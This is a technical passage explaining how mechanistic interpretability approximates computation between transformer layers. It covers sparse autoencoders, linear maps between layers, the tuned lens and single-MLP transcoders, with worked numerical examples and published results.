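# Cross-layer transcoders and learned approximations of the computation between language model layers

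## Transformer layers and what it means to approximate them

A cross-layer transcoder is a simplified, trained substitute for part of the computation inside a large language model. It is used in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behavior from its internal workings. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and the intermediate results are long lists of numbers that people can't interpret by reading them. Since 2023, researchers have trained simpler functions to approximate parts of this computation. Each function takes the model's state at one layer and predicts something that the same layer or a later one computes. Some of these functions are single matrices. Others, called transcoders, split the computation into thousands or millions of small units, with researchers hoping that a person can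 say what each one does. In a cross-layer transcoder, each unit can contribute to many layers. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used one in *Circuit Tracing* to trace how models at the AI company Anthropic arrive at particular words.

### The residual stream and the blocks that write to it

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of a few hundred numbers in small models and tens of thousands in the largest. Every layer then adds something to every token's vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, and layers affect one another only through it.

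Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions. Each of its several heads performs two separable operations. It computes weights for how much the current token draws on each earlier token, and it copies a transformed part of those tokens' vectors to the current position. In "The capital of France is", a head might carry information about France to the position of "is", where the model predicts the next word. If the weights are held fixed, the copying is linear.

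The other block, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on one position at a time. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get a wider vector, typically four times as wide, and then applies a nonlinear function to each entry. A common choice is ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. A second matrix maps the result back to the original width. The entries of the wide vector are the block's neurons.

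Write h^ℓ for the residual stream after layer ℓ, x^ℓ for the vector that layer ℓ's MLP reads, and y^ℓ for that MLP's output. One layer then computes

x^ℓ = h^(ℓ−1) + Attn^ℓ(h^(ℓ−1))

y^ℓ = MLP^ℓ(x^ℓ)

h^ℓ = h^(ℓ−1) + Attn^ℓ(h^(ℓ−1)) + y^ℓ

The equations omit normalization, which rescales the vector before each block takes it as input. In some models, such as the Pythia family, the attention and MLP blocks run in parallel, so the MLP takes h^(ℓ−1) directly as input.

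Each block adds its output to its input, so h^ℓ is the original token vector plus the outputs of all the blocks so far. Layer 3's output is still available to layer 20 unless a block in between adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues express such a long-range link as a "virtual weight", the product of the earlier layer's output matrix and the later layer's input matrix. A description that only connects neighboring layers will either miss these direct interactions or represent them as a chain of copies.

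### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the weight matrices to match would give a model that behaves identically. Researchers therefore look for meaningful directions instead. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out the view that a network represents a property of its input as a direction, and that an activation vector is the sum of the directions of the properties present, each scaled by the property's strength.

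The difficulty is that there may be more such directions than dimensions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d. Superposition is the use of these almost perpendicular directions to represent more properties than there are dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five properties in two dimensions. When the properties were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

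Neighboring directions in the pentagon are 72° apart, so a property with strength 1 also produces a reading of about 0.31 on each of the two neighboring directions. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negatives to zero removes this interference, but it also shrinks the true signal to 0.69. If two properties are present at once, their false readings can add up to more than 0.31, so the subtraction doesn't fully remove them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, describes the same tradeoff for nonlinear decoding in general, which suppresses rare, small interference but shrinks the values.

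Superposition, which is still a hypothesis for large language models, would explain why so many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, cite evidence that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as learned features do. The case for using learned features instead of neurons is therefore weaker than it seemed in 2022, though most work on transcoders starts from it.

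The standard tool for finding the directions is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It takes an activation h and computes

a = φ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec a + b_dec

where a has far more entries than h, almost all of them zero. Each entry is a feature, and from here on the word means such a learned unit. A feature's row of W_enc, its encoder, determines when it is active, and its column of W_dec, its decoder, is the direction it contributes to the reconstruction ĥ. Training minimizes the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² while keeping few features active. To find out what a feature stands for, researchers look at the texts that activate it most.

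Early SAEs enforced sparsity by penalizing the sum of the activations. Penalizing the number of active features would be more natural, but that number has zero gradient almost everywhere, so training could not reduce it directly. Penalizing the sum also shrinks the activations of features that are clearly present. The dominant alternatives are now JumpReLU and TopK. JumpReLU gives each feature a learned threshold, leaves values above it unchanged and sets the rest to zero. TopK keeps the K largest values at each token. For example, if four features have raw values 0.4, 0.9, 1.5 and 3.0, JumpReLU with every threshold at 1.0 keeps the last two, and TopK with K = 3 keeps the last three. The number of active features varies from token to token under JumpReLU but is fixed under TopK.

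### What an SAE leaves out

Suppose a researcher trains one SAE on the input of an MLP and another on its output. Each SAE gives a readable list of features for any token. The researcher still doesn't know how the MLP computes the output features from the input features, because every feature is a mixture of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) illustrate the gap with surnames in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. An experiment on one prompt might show that an input feature for Polish surnames causes a certain output feature to activate. This result isn't enough to determine whether a feature for English surnames would do the same on another prompt, or whether the Polish feature is ever active when the output feature is not. The strength of the connection depends on which neurons are active, which changes with the input. Averaging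 over many prompts gives a general figure but hides what happened on any one of them.

A transcoder is a sparse model trained on the transformation itself, so it reads x^ℓ and predicts y^ℓ. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) describes the move from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to transcoders as a shift from modeling representation to modeling computation, and argues that researchers at first underrated how much this changed. An SAE with odd features still gives a valid, if awkward, description of what an activation contains, but a transcoder can produce the right outputs through a different computation from the one it is meant to approximate.

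### The choices behind any approximation

Fitting a function to part of a model requires choosing which state it takes as input, what it must predict, which class of functions to allow, and whether it has one target or many.

An approximation is limited by the information in its input. A function that takes only one token's vector at layer 10 does not receive the information that attention later brings in from other tokens, so it can only estimate that information from statistical regularities.

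How accurate an approximation of a layer appears depends heavily on its target. In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) compared the residual stream before and after single layers and found an almost perfectly linear relation, with a similarity score of 0.99 out of 1. The score dropped when they subtracted the incoming stream and compared only what the layer had added, because a layer's contribution is small next to the total. If the stream has length 100 and a layer adds a vector of length 5, a prediction that just copies the input is off by only 0.25% in squared length, yet it captures nothing the layer did. Learning what the layer itself does requires predicting the change, or the output of a particular block.

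That target is much harder for a linear map to approximate. In GPT-2, a small early model from OpenAI, the best linear fit to the most nonlinear MLP blocks leaves more than 70% of the output's variance unexplained, according to *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026). Adding products of pairs of inputs improved the fit by a median of less than one percentage point across 36 blocks, some of them from other models.

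Restricting the functions can still be useful. *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (2026) uses narrow families, such as rotations and low-rank matrices, to study what they fail to capture. At the other extreme, a second MLP as wide and dense as the first would fit well but be just as hard to interpret. Sparse models are a compromise because they are flexible overall but use few of their parts on any one token.

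Designs also differ in how many layers they target. When each model is trained on a single layer, a property that appears in several layers has to be learned again for each one. If several layers compute or carry one feature jointly, which researchers call cross-layer superposition, it makes sense to let one learned feature serve them all. The main designs compare as follows.

| Approximation | Reads | Predicts | Functions allowed | Targets |
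|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | one activation, such as h^ℓ | the same activation | sparse features | one |
| Linear map between layers | h^ℓ | the residual stream at a later layer | a matrix, often plus a constant | one |
| Per-layer transcoder | x^ℓ | y^ℓ | sparse features | one |
| Crosscoder | activations of several layers | those same activations | sparse features shared by the layers | many |
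| Cross-layer transcoder | x^ℓ, at every layer | y^ℓ and all later MLP outputs | sparse features | many |

### Measuring error and sparsity

The usual measure of error is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the squared prediction error, summed over tokens, divided by the summed squared distance of the true values from their mean. Suppose an MLP outputs a single number, and its values over four tokens are 2, 4, 6 and 8. The mean is 5, and the squared distances from it add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20. Predictions of 3, 4, 6 and 7 have squared errors adding up to 2, so the FVU is 2/20 = 0.1. Predicting the mean every time gives an FVU of 1. The FVU can also exceed 1, as with predictions of 8, 6, 4 and 2, which give 80/20 = 4.

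L0 measures sparsity as the average number of features active per token. If three tokens activate 3, 5 and 4 features, L0 is 4. With TopK, L0 is K. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) reports on TopK SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B that use 32, 64 or 128 features at a time out of 65,536. For methods that span the whole model, readers need to know whether L0 is per layer or summed across layers, because twelve layers with an L0 of 20 each have a summed L0 of 240. An FVU is hard to interpret without its L0, because allowing more active features is the easiest way to reduce the error.

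Even with both numbers, a low FVU can mislead, because it weights each direction by its variance and a few directions may hold nearly all of it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the variance outside the single dominant direction unexplained. High-variance directions also aren't necessarily the ones the model relies on. In a test from *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026), keeping only the 8 directions, out of 768, that held 95% of the variance raised a model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 47 to 3,441.

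### Three separate questions

FVU is a first measure of how well the approximation predicts the block's output. A better test is to replace the original block with the approximation and measure how much worse the model gets at predicting the next token, as Dunefsky and colleagues did. Even if this works for one block, it may not work for several. Replacing the last block of Mistral 7B with a linear map raised perplexity by only 1.71, but in the sequential test in *Variance Is Not Importance*, perplexity had risen by 151 after five replacements. The errors added up along the residual stream, and each replacement also changed the inputs to the later maps.

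An accurate approximation is not necessarily one that a person can understand. Sparsity helps with understanding, since a list of 50 active features is easier to inspect than thousands of neurons, but an active feature may still have no discernible meaning. Most evaluations test whether the texts that activate a feature have something in common. Barez and colleagues propose a more demanding test of whether people who are given the explanation predict the model's behavior on new inputs better than people without it.

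An approximation can pass both tests and still not work the way the model does. In a toy example by Olah, the model takes the absolute value of each entry of a vector, using two ReLU neurons per entry, and a transcoder trained on varied data recovers exactly those neurons. When Olah made a single input, with ones in its first three entries and zeros elsewhere, account for 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that detected this whole input and produced the whole output. The sparsity penalty is smaller for one active feature than for three, which favors this shortcut. The outputs are right and the feature is easy to describe, but nothing in the original network corresponds to it.

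This transcoder lacks mechanistic faithfulness, meaning that it does not work by the same intermediate steps as the model. Olah notes that a transcoder can diverge only so far from the model's mechanism, because it replaces one step at a time and each step has to match the model's true state. By the same reasoning, an approximation that spans many layers can diverge further.

Unstable features can be a warning sign, though an ambiguous one. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 strongest features before and after. The average overlap (features in both lists divided by features in either) was 0.37 for SAEs on GPT-2 and 0.79 for transcoders. But GPT-2 itself changed its predicted next token in 21% of these rewordings, so some of the instability comes from the model rather than its substitute.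 A more direct check is to disturb the model and its substitute in the same way and compare their responses. Ameisen and colleagues define mechanistic faithfulness by how closely those responses match.

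## Linear maps from an earlier layer to a later one (from 2023)

The simplest learned approximation is a single matrix that predicts the residual stream h^ℓ' at a later layer from the residual stream h^ℓ at an earlier one. It approximates all the computation between the two layers, including attention, but is applied to each token position separately. Estimates of how much such a matrix captures range from nearly everything to very little, and much of the disagreement comes from the choice of target.

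### Fitting the matrix

To fit the map, a researcher runs text through the model and records the pair (h^ℓ, h^ℓ') at many token positions. Let u and v be the earlier and later states after subtracting their averages over all tokens. The best matrix A minimizes the mean squared error

E‖v − A u‖²

where E stands for the average over tokens. At the minimum the derivative with respect to A is zero:

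−2 E[(v − A u) uᵀ] = 0

Solving for A gives

A = E[v uᵀ] (E[u uᵀ])⁻¹

The second factor is the inverse of the earlier state's covariance matrix. Adding the constant b = mean(h^ℓ') − A · mean(h^ℓ) makes the average prediction equal the average later state. The zero-derivative condition also means that the remaining error is uncorrelated with every coordinate of the input, so no other matrix would fit the same data better.

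How well the matrix fits depends on the data as well as on the function. For example, suppose a model component squares a single number. On the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4, the best line is 5x − 5, which predicts 0, 5, 10 and 15, while the true values are 1, 4, 9 and 16. The FVU is 4/129, or about 0.03, so the line explains about 97% of the variance. On the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2, the best line is flat and the FVU is 1.

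The covariance matrix is also hard to invert accurately, because a few directions hold most of the variance. Researchers either add a small constant to its diagonal (ridge regression) or use a pseudoinverse, which ignores directions with no variation. Training the linear map by gradient descent is riskier. For one early MLP in GPT-2, *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* reports that a map trained for 3,000 steps explained only about 25% of the output variance, while the exact solution explained 95%. The trained map alone would have made the block look strongly nonlinear.

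### Jumping over layers in GPT-2 and BERT

In *Jump to Conclusions*, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) fitted such matrices between every pair of layers in each of two models, a 48-layer GPT-2 and a 24-layer BERT (a Google model that fills in masked words). They recorded the states at one random position in each of 9,000 Wikipedia sentences and solved the regression without a constant term. They tested the matrices on another 3,000 sentences.

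The baseline was to copy the early state unchanged. Many earlier studies had done this implicitly by reading intermediate states as if they were final ones. Throughout both models, the matrices predicted later states better than copying did. In BERT, copying failed completely between most pairs of layers.

Beating copying is a modest achievement, because a matrix can do it even when nothing of interest happens between the two layers. If later states were simply twice as large as earlier ones, for example, copying would leave a quarter of the variance unexplained and a matrix would leave none. Yom Din and colleagues therefore also mapped an intermediate state to the final layer, converted the result into next-token probabilities, and checked whether its top token matched the model's own. In the early layers of GPT-2, the top token matched 28% to 45% of the time and was among the model's ten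 most likely tokens 62% to 82% of the time. Up to layer 44, the matrix beat copying by more than 20 percentage points on exact matches.

Some of this success may come from simple word statistics. At layer 0 the state contains only the current token and its position, so a matrix applied there can only use the tendency of some words to follow others. A match between an early prediction and the final one therefore doesn't show that the model had already computed its answer at the earlier layer.

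The matrices carried over reasonably well to other text. When the researchers fitted them on Wikipedia and tested them on news sentences, or the reverse, the exact-match rate dropped by an average of 5.5% and 8% across layers for a 24-layer GPT-2, and hardly changed for BERT. They also found that combining some real layers with some linear jumps could work better than a single jump to the end.

Yom Din and colleagues then tested which part of a layer can be replaced by a linear map with the least harm. In the 24-layer GPT-2, they fitted separate matrices to the attention blocks, the MLPs and the normalization steps. From a chosen layer onward, they replaced every component of one type and left the others unchanged. Replacing attention did the least harm, which is surprising because it stopped all movement of information between positions from that layer on. They suggest that most of this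 movement is finished early. They also suggest that linear replacements of the MLPs or the normalization may do more harm because they disturb the attention computations that follow.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens has a different target. Its starting point is the logit lens, a 2020 technique by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, which applies the model's final normalization and output matrix W_U directly to an intermediate state:

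softmax(W_U norm(h^ℓ))

Using the logit lens amounts to assuming that all later layers add nothing. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, showed that this assumption can fail badly. In the models BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top prediction was often just the input token in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens systematically favored some words over others, with a bias of 4 to 5 bits in most layers. For comparison, the corresponding difference between the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model was 0.0068 bits.

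Their remedy was to insert a learned matrix and constant for each layer:

softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h^ℓ + b_ℓ))

The constant makes up for the average contribution of the skipped layers, while the matrix corrects for changes in how the model represents the same information at different depths. Training minimizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's final probability distribution is from the lens's. If the model gives two candidate words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the lens gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23.

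Regression penalizes errors in high-variance directions even if the output matrix ignores those directions, while the tuned lens penalizes only errors that change the predicted probabilities. A tuned lens matrix may therefore give good predictions but approximate the later activation poorly. The tuned lens objective also has no closed-form solution. Belrose and colleagues started each matrix at the identity and trained it for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. Training the matrices for a full set of layers took under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

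The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every depth, on models of up to 20 billion parameters. A matrix trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers with only a modest loss, which suggests that the representation changes gradually. Matrices trained on Meta's LLaMA 13B also worked well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model derived from it.

Belrose and colleagues then tested whether the lens depends on the same information as the model. They searched for the directions in the residual stream that most affected the lens's output, erased each by setting it to its average value, and measured the effect on the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's effect on the lens and its effect on the model was 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model. In a second test, on Pythia 160M, they replaced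 the values along the ten most influential directions with values from another text. The predictions of the lens and the model tended to change in similar ways, more so in later layers.

These tests show that the lens uses information the model also uses, but not that it uses it in the same order. Suppose a prompt asks for the currency of the country where Kyoto is. A middle layer might represent Japan before a later layer produces "yen". The training objective rewards the lens for predicting "yen" as early as any statistical cue allows, but doesn't reward it for displaying "Japan". According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues found in 2026 that the tuned lens tends to jump to the final answer on prompts with unstated intermediate steps. Barez and colleagues add that it does so more aggressively than the logit lens, even though its predictions are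 better.

### Why successive layers look almost linear

The similarity of 0.99 that Razzhigaev and colleagues found between successive layers comes from the same regression. They subtracted the averages, scaled both sets of states to a total size of 1, and computed 1 minus the smallest squared error any matrix could achieve, which equals 1 − FVU.

Copying the input can be enough to explain 99% of the variance in the next state. Suppose the states average to zero and have norm 10, and a layer adds an update of norm 1 that is orthogonal to the state and also averages to zero. The copy's squared error is 1 and the next state's squared norm is 101, so the FVU is just under 1%. The FVU on the update alone is 100%, because copying the input amounts to predicting an update of zero.

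The relation holds for any matrix. If A predicts the next state, then A − I predicts the update, where I is the identity matrix, and both predictions have exactly the same error. Only the denominator changes:

FVU(next state) = FVU(update) × variance of update / variance of next state

In the example, a prediction that uses no information about the layer already scores 0.990, and a perfect prediction scores 1. A matrix that explained half of the update's variance would therefore raise the score only to 0.995.

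Razzhigaev and colleagues noticed the effect of the incoming stream themselves. They also trained small models with a penalty that pushed the states of successive layers to point in similar directions. What the layers added to the stream became less linear, and the average score of a 650-million-parameter model on a set of language tasks rose from 43.3 to 46.1. They hypothesize that the layers compensated for the restriction with more nonlinear processing.

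*Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) still cites the original result in its stronger form, as a reason to treat each step between layers as approximately linear. That approximation is safe for predicting the next state, but it does not imply that the layer's own contribution is linear.

*ReSAE* (2026) uses the same regression more carefully, to remove what a layer merely passes on. It fits a matrix and a constant between selected layers, subtracts the prediction from the later state, and trains a sparse autoencoder on the remainder. Each autoencoder is meant to cover only what is new at its layer, but the subtraction also removes any newly computed result that is linearly predictable from the earlier state.

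### Estimates for single layers and MLP blocks

In *CAST*, Fu, Liao and colleagues (2025) tried to characterize layers by the fitted matrices themselves. They ran 2,000 Wikipedia sequences through four models and recorded states after normalization but before the residual connection. They estimated each layer's matrix with a pseudoinverse and counted the directions it transmits with appreciable strength, a number they call the effective rank. In GPT-2, whose states have 768 dimensions, the effective rank was 740 at layer 1, 323 at layer 3 and 756 at layer 11. They interpret this pattern as compression followed by expansion.

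The error of these fits grew with depth, from 8.9% at layer 1 to 38.4% at layer 11 if read as a percentage of the output's norm. Squaring these figures gives about 0.8% and 15%, which are close to FVUs but not identical, because the formula divides by the full output rather than by its variation around the mean. When Fu and colleagues repeated the analysis with nonlinear functions of the states, the errors were lower and the effective rank stayed high at every layer. The compression may therefore be a property of the linear part of what the layers do, or of the fitting method, rather than of the layers as a whole.

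A sharper test is to predict an MLP's output y^ℓ from its input x^ℓ, so that the target doesn't include a copy of the residual stream. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* ran this test on all twelve MLPs in each of three small models, using the exact least-squares solution and held-out text. The shares of variance explained (1 − FVU) were as follows, with blocks numbered from 0.

| Block | GPT-2 | Pythia-160M | llama-160m |
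|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The table shows no general relationship between depth and linearity. GPT-2 and Pythia-160M have the same width, number of layers and activation function, but their profiles are very different, so the degree of linearity must come from training and not from the architecture. The profiles were nearly the same on *Moby-Dick* and on a book of mathematical puzzles, with correlations of at least 0.95. These results may not hold for larger models. In two blocks of TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, a linear map explained only 4% to 7% of the variance.

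A block can score highly mainly because one direction dominates its output. GPT-2's block 2 scores 0.996, but nearly all of its output variance lies in one direction. A rank-1 matrix does almost as well as the full one, and the full map explains only 16% of the variance in the median output coordinate. Pythia's block 0 scores lower, at 0.92, but it is linear almost throughout. Its map explains 89% of the variance in the median coordinate and needs 376 directions.

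Replacing a block with its linear fit can worsen the model's predictions considerably even when the fit scores high. In llama-160m, replacing block 0, which scores 0.96, raised perplexity by 76, from a baseline of about 41. In GPT-2, replacing block 0, which scores 0.79, raised it by only 2.6, from about 64.

*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) runs this replacement test on six models of comparable or larger size, one MLP at a time. In GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, no replacement raised perplexity by more than 3.7%. In Pythia-2.8B, the increase was 1.9% at layer 10 but 513% at layer 0, and in Pythia-160M it was at least 8.6% at all five layers tested. Balogh concludes that most MLP computation is nearly linear. But the low scores in the middle of the smaller GPT-2 suggest that a single MLP may often matter so little to the final prediction that even a poor substitute does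 little harm. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the linear map with a constant, such as the MLP's average output.

Balogh also tested whether the need for nonlinearity depends on the word. A simple classifier chose between the matrix and the real MLP at each position. In GPT-2 Medium, it used the matrix at 25% to 56% of positions while raising perplexity by less than 1%. But a list of tokens that seemed to need the real MLP was useless on new text. How much linearizing a given token hurt predictions on one set of Wikipedia articles had a correlation of only 0.04 with how much it hurt them on another. The same word needed the nonlinear computation in some contexts and not in others.

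The fit also depends on what the earlier layers do. The linear fits in *Variance Is Not Importance* explained 93% of the variance for the last block of Mistral 7B but only 17% for the first. Over the five successive replacements mentioned earlier, the fit fell from 0.94 to 0.60. As in the squaring example, a matrix fitted on one range of inputs may be wrong on another.

### What maps on single tokens leave out

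Using one matrix for all inputs is a severe restriction, so letting the matrix vary might remove part of the error. *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* tests this by fitting a separate map for each token's state. The method finds the 64 most similar states in the data and fits a map from their values at one layer to their values at the next. Each map still takes only one position as input. The experiments covered about 17,000 pairs of states per layer in seven models, including two Mamba models, which move information between positions without attention.

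The predicted updates pointed in almost the same direction as the real ones, but the errors pointed in different directions, many of them more than 60° from the predicted update. The study then replaced each real state with the predicted one, ran the remaining layers, and measured how far the output distribution moved. Larger errors tended to come with larger changes in the output. The rank correlation averaged between 0.80 and 0.91 in the four Pythia models, but only 0.32 in DistilGPT2, a compressed version of GPT-2.

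The study presents this as evidence that the important computation is concentrated in what the maps miss. The correlation alone is weak support, since almost any larger disturbance should change the output more. Showing this would require comparing the maps' errors with random errors of the same size.

Small neural networks had a slightly larger average error than the linear maps (0.43 against 0.41) but changed the output only about half as much. Where the linear maps did worst, the networks reduced the error only from 0.62 to 0.57 but cut the change in output by two thirds. The linear maps must therefore have missed something small that has a large effect on the output and that a nonlinear function of the same single token could recover. Attention to other tokens can't account for that part of the error.

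### Prediction and influence

A second way to summarize the computation between two layers in one matrix is to measure how the later state would respond to a small change in the earlier one. This gives a different matrix from the one that best predicts the later state. The Jacobian, the matrix of all these responses, differs from input to input, so Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over a thousand prompts and called the result the Jacobian lens. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that this matrix comes from the model's local behavior, not from training on a decoding objective.

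A one-dimensional example shows how the regression slope and the local slope can differ. Suppose a component computes x³ and its input is always 1 or −1. The line y = x predicts the output perfectly, so regression gives a slope of 1. The local slope is 3x², which is 3 at both inputs, so a small change to the input has three times the effect that the regression slope predicts. The regression slope would equal the average local slope if the inputs followed a Gaussian distribution, but residual streams don't. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) compared the two matrices for what a layer writes and found a cosine similarity of 0.44 on real states and 0.98 on artificial Gaussian-like states with the same mean and covariance.

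A regression map can thus predict a layer well but still be wrong about the effects of an intervention. The Jacobian describes only small changes, and an average of Jacobians over many inputs may not fit any particular one. No single matrix can be exact for every input. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) shows how to rewrite a model as an exactly equivalent linear system by holding its nonlinear terms fixed, but each input requires its own system.

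A good linear fit shows that, on text like that used for fitting, the earlier state already contains much of the information needed to predict the later one. For adjacent layers, even this means little unless the earlier state, which the residual stream copies forward, is subtracted from the target. Because the matrix maps one state directly to the other, it cannot be used to identify which intermediate results the model computed or which neurons produced them. For an MLP, a matrix can approximate at most the linear part of the computation, as it does in later "skip" transcoders, where it runs alongside the sparse features.

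## Transcoders as sparse substitutes for one MLP (2024)

A matrix fitted to an MLP cannot represent a rule such as "respond only if both properties are present". Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(p + q − 1), where p and q each equal 1 if their property is present and 0 if it is absent. The neuron outputs 1 if both properties are present and 0 otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common, the best linear fit is 0.5p + 0.5q − 0.25. This fit explains two thirds of the variance, but it predicts a response of 0.25 when only one property is present. Nobody could recover the rule from its coefficients.

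Placing an SAE on each side of the MLP doesn't solve the problem. Take an input feature with decoder direction d and an output feature with encoder direction e. If neuron n has input weights r_n and output weights w_n, and the neurons use ReLU, then a small increase in the input feature changes the output feature's reading in proportion to

Σ (e · w_n)(r_n · d), summed over the neurons active on this token.

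The sum can have thousands of terms, and different terms drop out on different tokens. The Alignment Forum post *finding sparse linear connections between features in llms* tried to bypass the neurons by fitting a sparse linear map from the SAE features before an MLP to those after it. One output feature in layer 1 came out as 0.26 times a feature for "former", plus 0.23 times a feature for "old", plus 0.10 times a third feature. Such formulas are easy to read, but the approach is limited to features that behave linearly.

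### Encoder, decoder and loss

A transcoder keeps the nonlinearity and gives each feature its own. For the MLP at layer ℓ, Dunefsky and colleagues compute

a^ℓ = ReLU(W_enc x^ℓ + b_enc)

ŷ^ℓ = W_dec a^ℓ + b_dec

and train the weights to minimize

‖y^ℓ − ŷ^ℓ‖² + λ Σ_i a_i^ℓ

The first term is the prediction error, the second penalizes activation, and λ sets the balance between them. An SAE on the MLP's output has the same form, except that its encoder takes y^ℓ instead of x^ℓ. The SAE therefore compresses a vector it is given, while the transcoder has to compute that vector from the MLP's input.

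The transcoder is an MLP with one hidden layer, much wider than the original MLP's and with most of its features inactive on any given input. Dunefsky and colleagues gave it 32 features per dimension of the residual stream, which comes to 24,576 for the smallest GPT-2. They trained on 60 million tokens of web text, and each run took between half an hour and three and a half hours on one GPU. Others had already suggested the idea, under names such as "MLP stretchers", but had not explored it in detail.

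### Separating the input from the weights

The main benefit of this design appears when a researcher asks why a feature in a later layer ℓ' is active. Let e_j be the encoder of that feature, and d_i the decoder of feature i in an earlier layer ℓ. While feature j is active, its ReLU changes nothing, so its activation is

a_j^ℓ' = e_j · x^ℓ' + b_j

The vector x^ℓ' is a sum that includes the output of every earlier block, so the part of a_j^ℓ' that comes from the MLP at layer ℓ is e_j · y^ℓ. Replacing y^ℓ with the transcoder's prediction gives

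e_j · y^ℓ ≈ Σ_i a_i^ℓ (d_i · e_j) + e_j · b_dec

Feature i thus contributes

a_i^ℓ × (d_i · e_j)

The activation a_i^ℓ changes with the prompt, but the product d_i · e_j depends only on the trained weights.

For example, suppose a later feature responds to semicolons in academic citations and has the encoder (1, 2, 0). An earlier semicolon feature has the decoder (2, 1, 0), and an earlier feature for computer code has the decoder (0, −1, 3). The products of these decoders with the encoder are 4 and −2. In an academic article, the semicolon feature is active at 1.5 and the code feature is inactive, so the later feature receives 1.5 × 4 = 6. In a program, the semicolon feature is again active at 1.5 but the code feature is active at 4, so the later feature receives 6 + 4 × (−2) = −2. If nothing else contributes, the later feature is active in the article and inactive in the program. Someone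 who had only looked at the article could still tell from the weights that the code feature suppresses the citation feature.

Contributions that pass through an attention head take a similar form. If the head gives an earlier token weight s and copies its vector through the matrix W_OV, the contribution is a_i^ℓ × s × (e_j · W_OV d_i). Dunefsky and colleagues take s as given, so their method traces what information the head moves but not why it attends to that token. They also treat normalization as multiplication by a constant, which they measure on the prompt. To trace a whole circuit, they find the strongest contributors to a feature, then the strongest contributors to those, and so on back to the tokens.

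The weights can also link a feature directly to the vocabulary. Multiplying a feature's encoder vector by each token's embedding shows which tokens would activate the feature most. For one feature in GPT-2's first MLP, the top tokens were fragments such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski".

Dunefsky and colleagues tested this method by picking features at random from one GPT-2 transcoder and trying to work out what each detected without seeing the prompts. For one feature, the current token's contribution came from semicolon features in earlier layers, and the contributions from preceding tokens came from features for years, surnames and an opening parenthesis. They guessed that the feature detects semicolons between citations, and the texts that activated it most confirmed this. Because first-layer features almost reveal the hidden tokens, they repeated the exercise on other features without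 using first-layer activations.

The product d_i · e_j describes what feature i would contribute to feature j if feature i were active, but it may never be active when feature j matters. Features share a limited number of dimensions, so two unrelated ones can have a large product by accident. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) calls these products interference weights when they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior. In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, many pairs of features were never active together across millions of tokens. A list of the largest products can therefore mislead unless checked against real activations.

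### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

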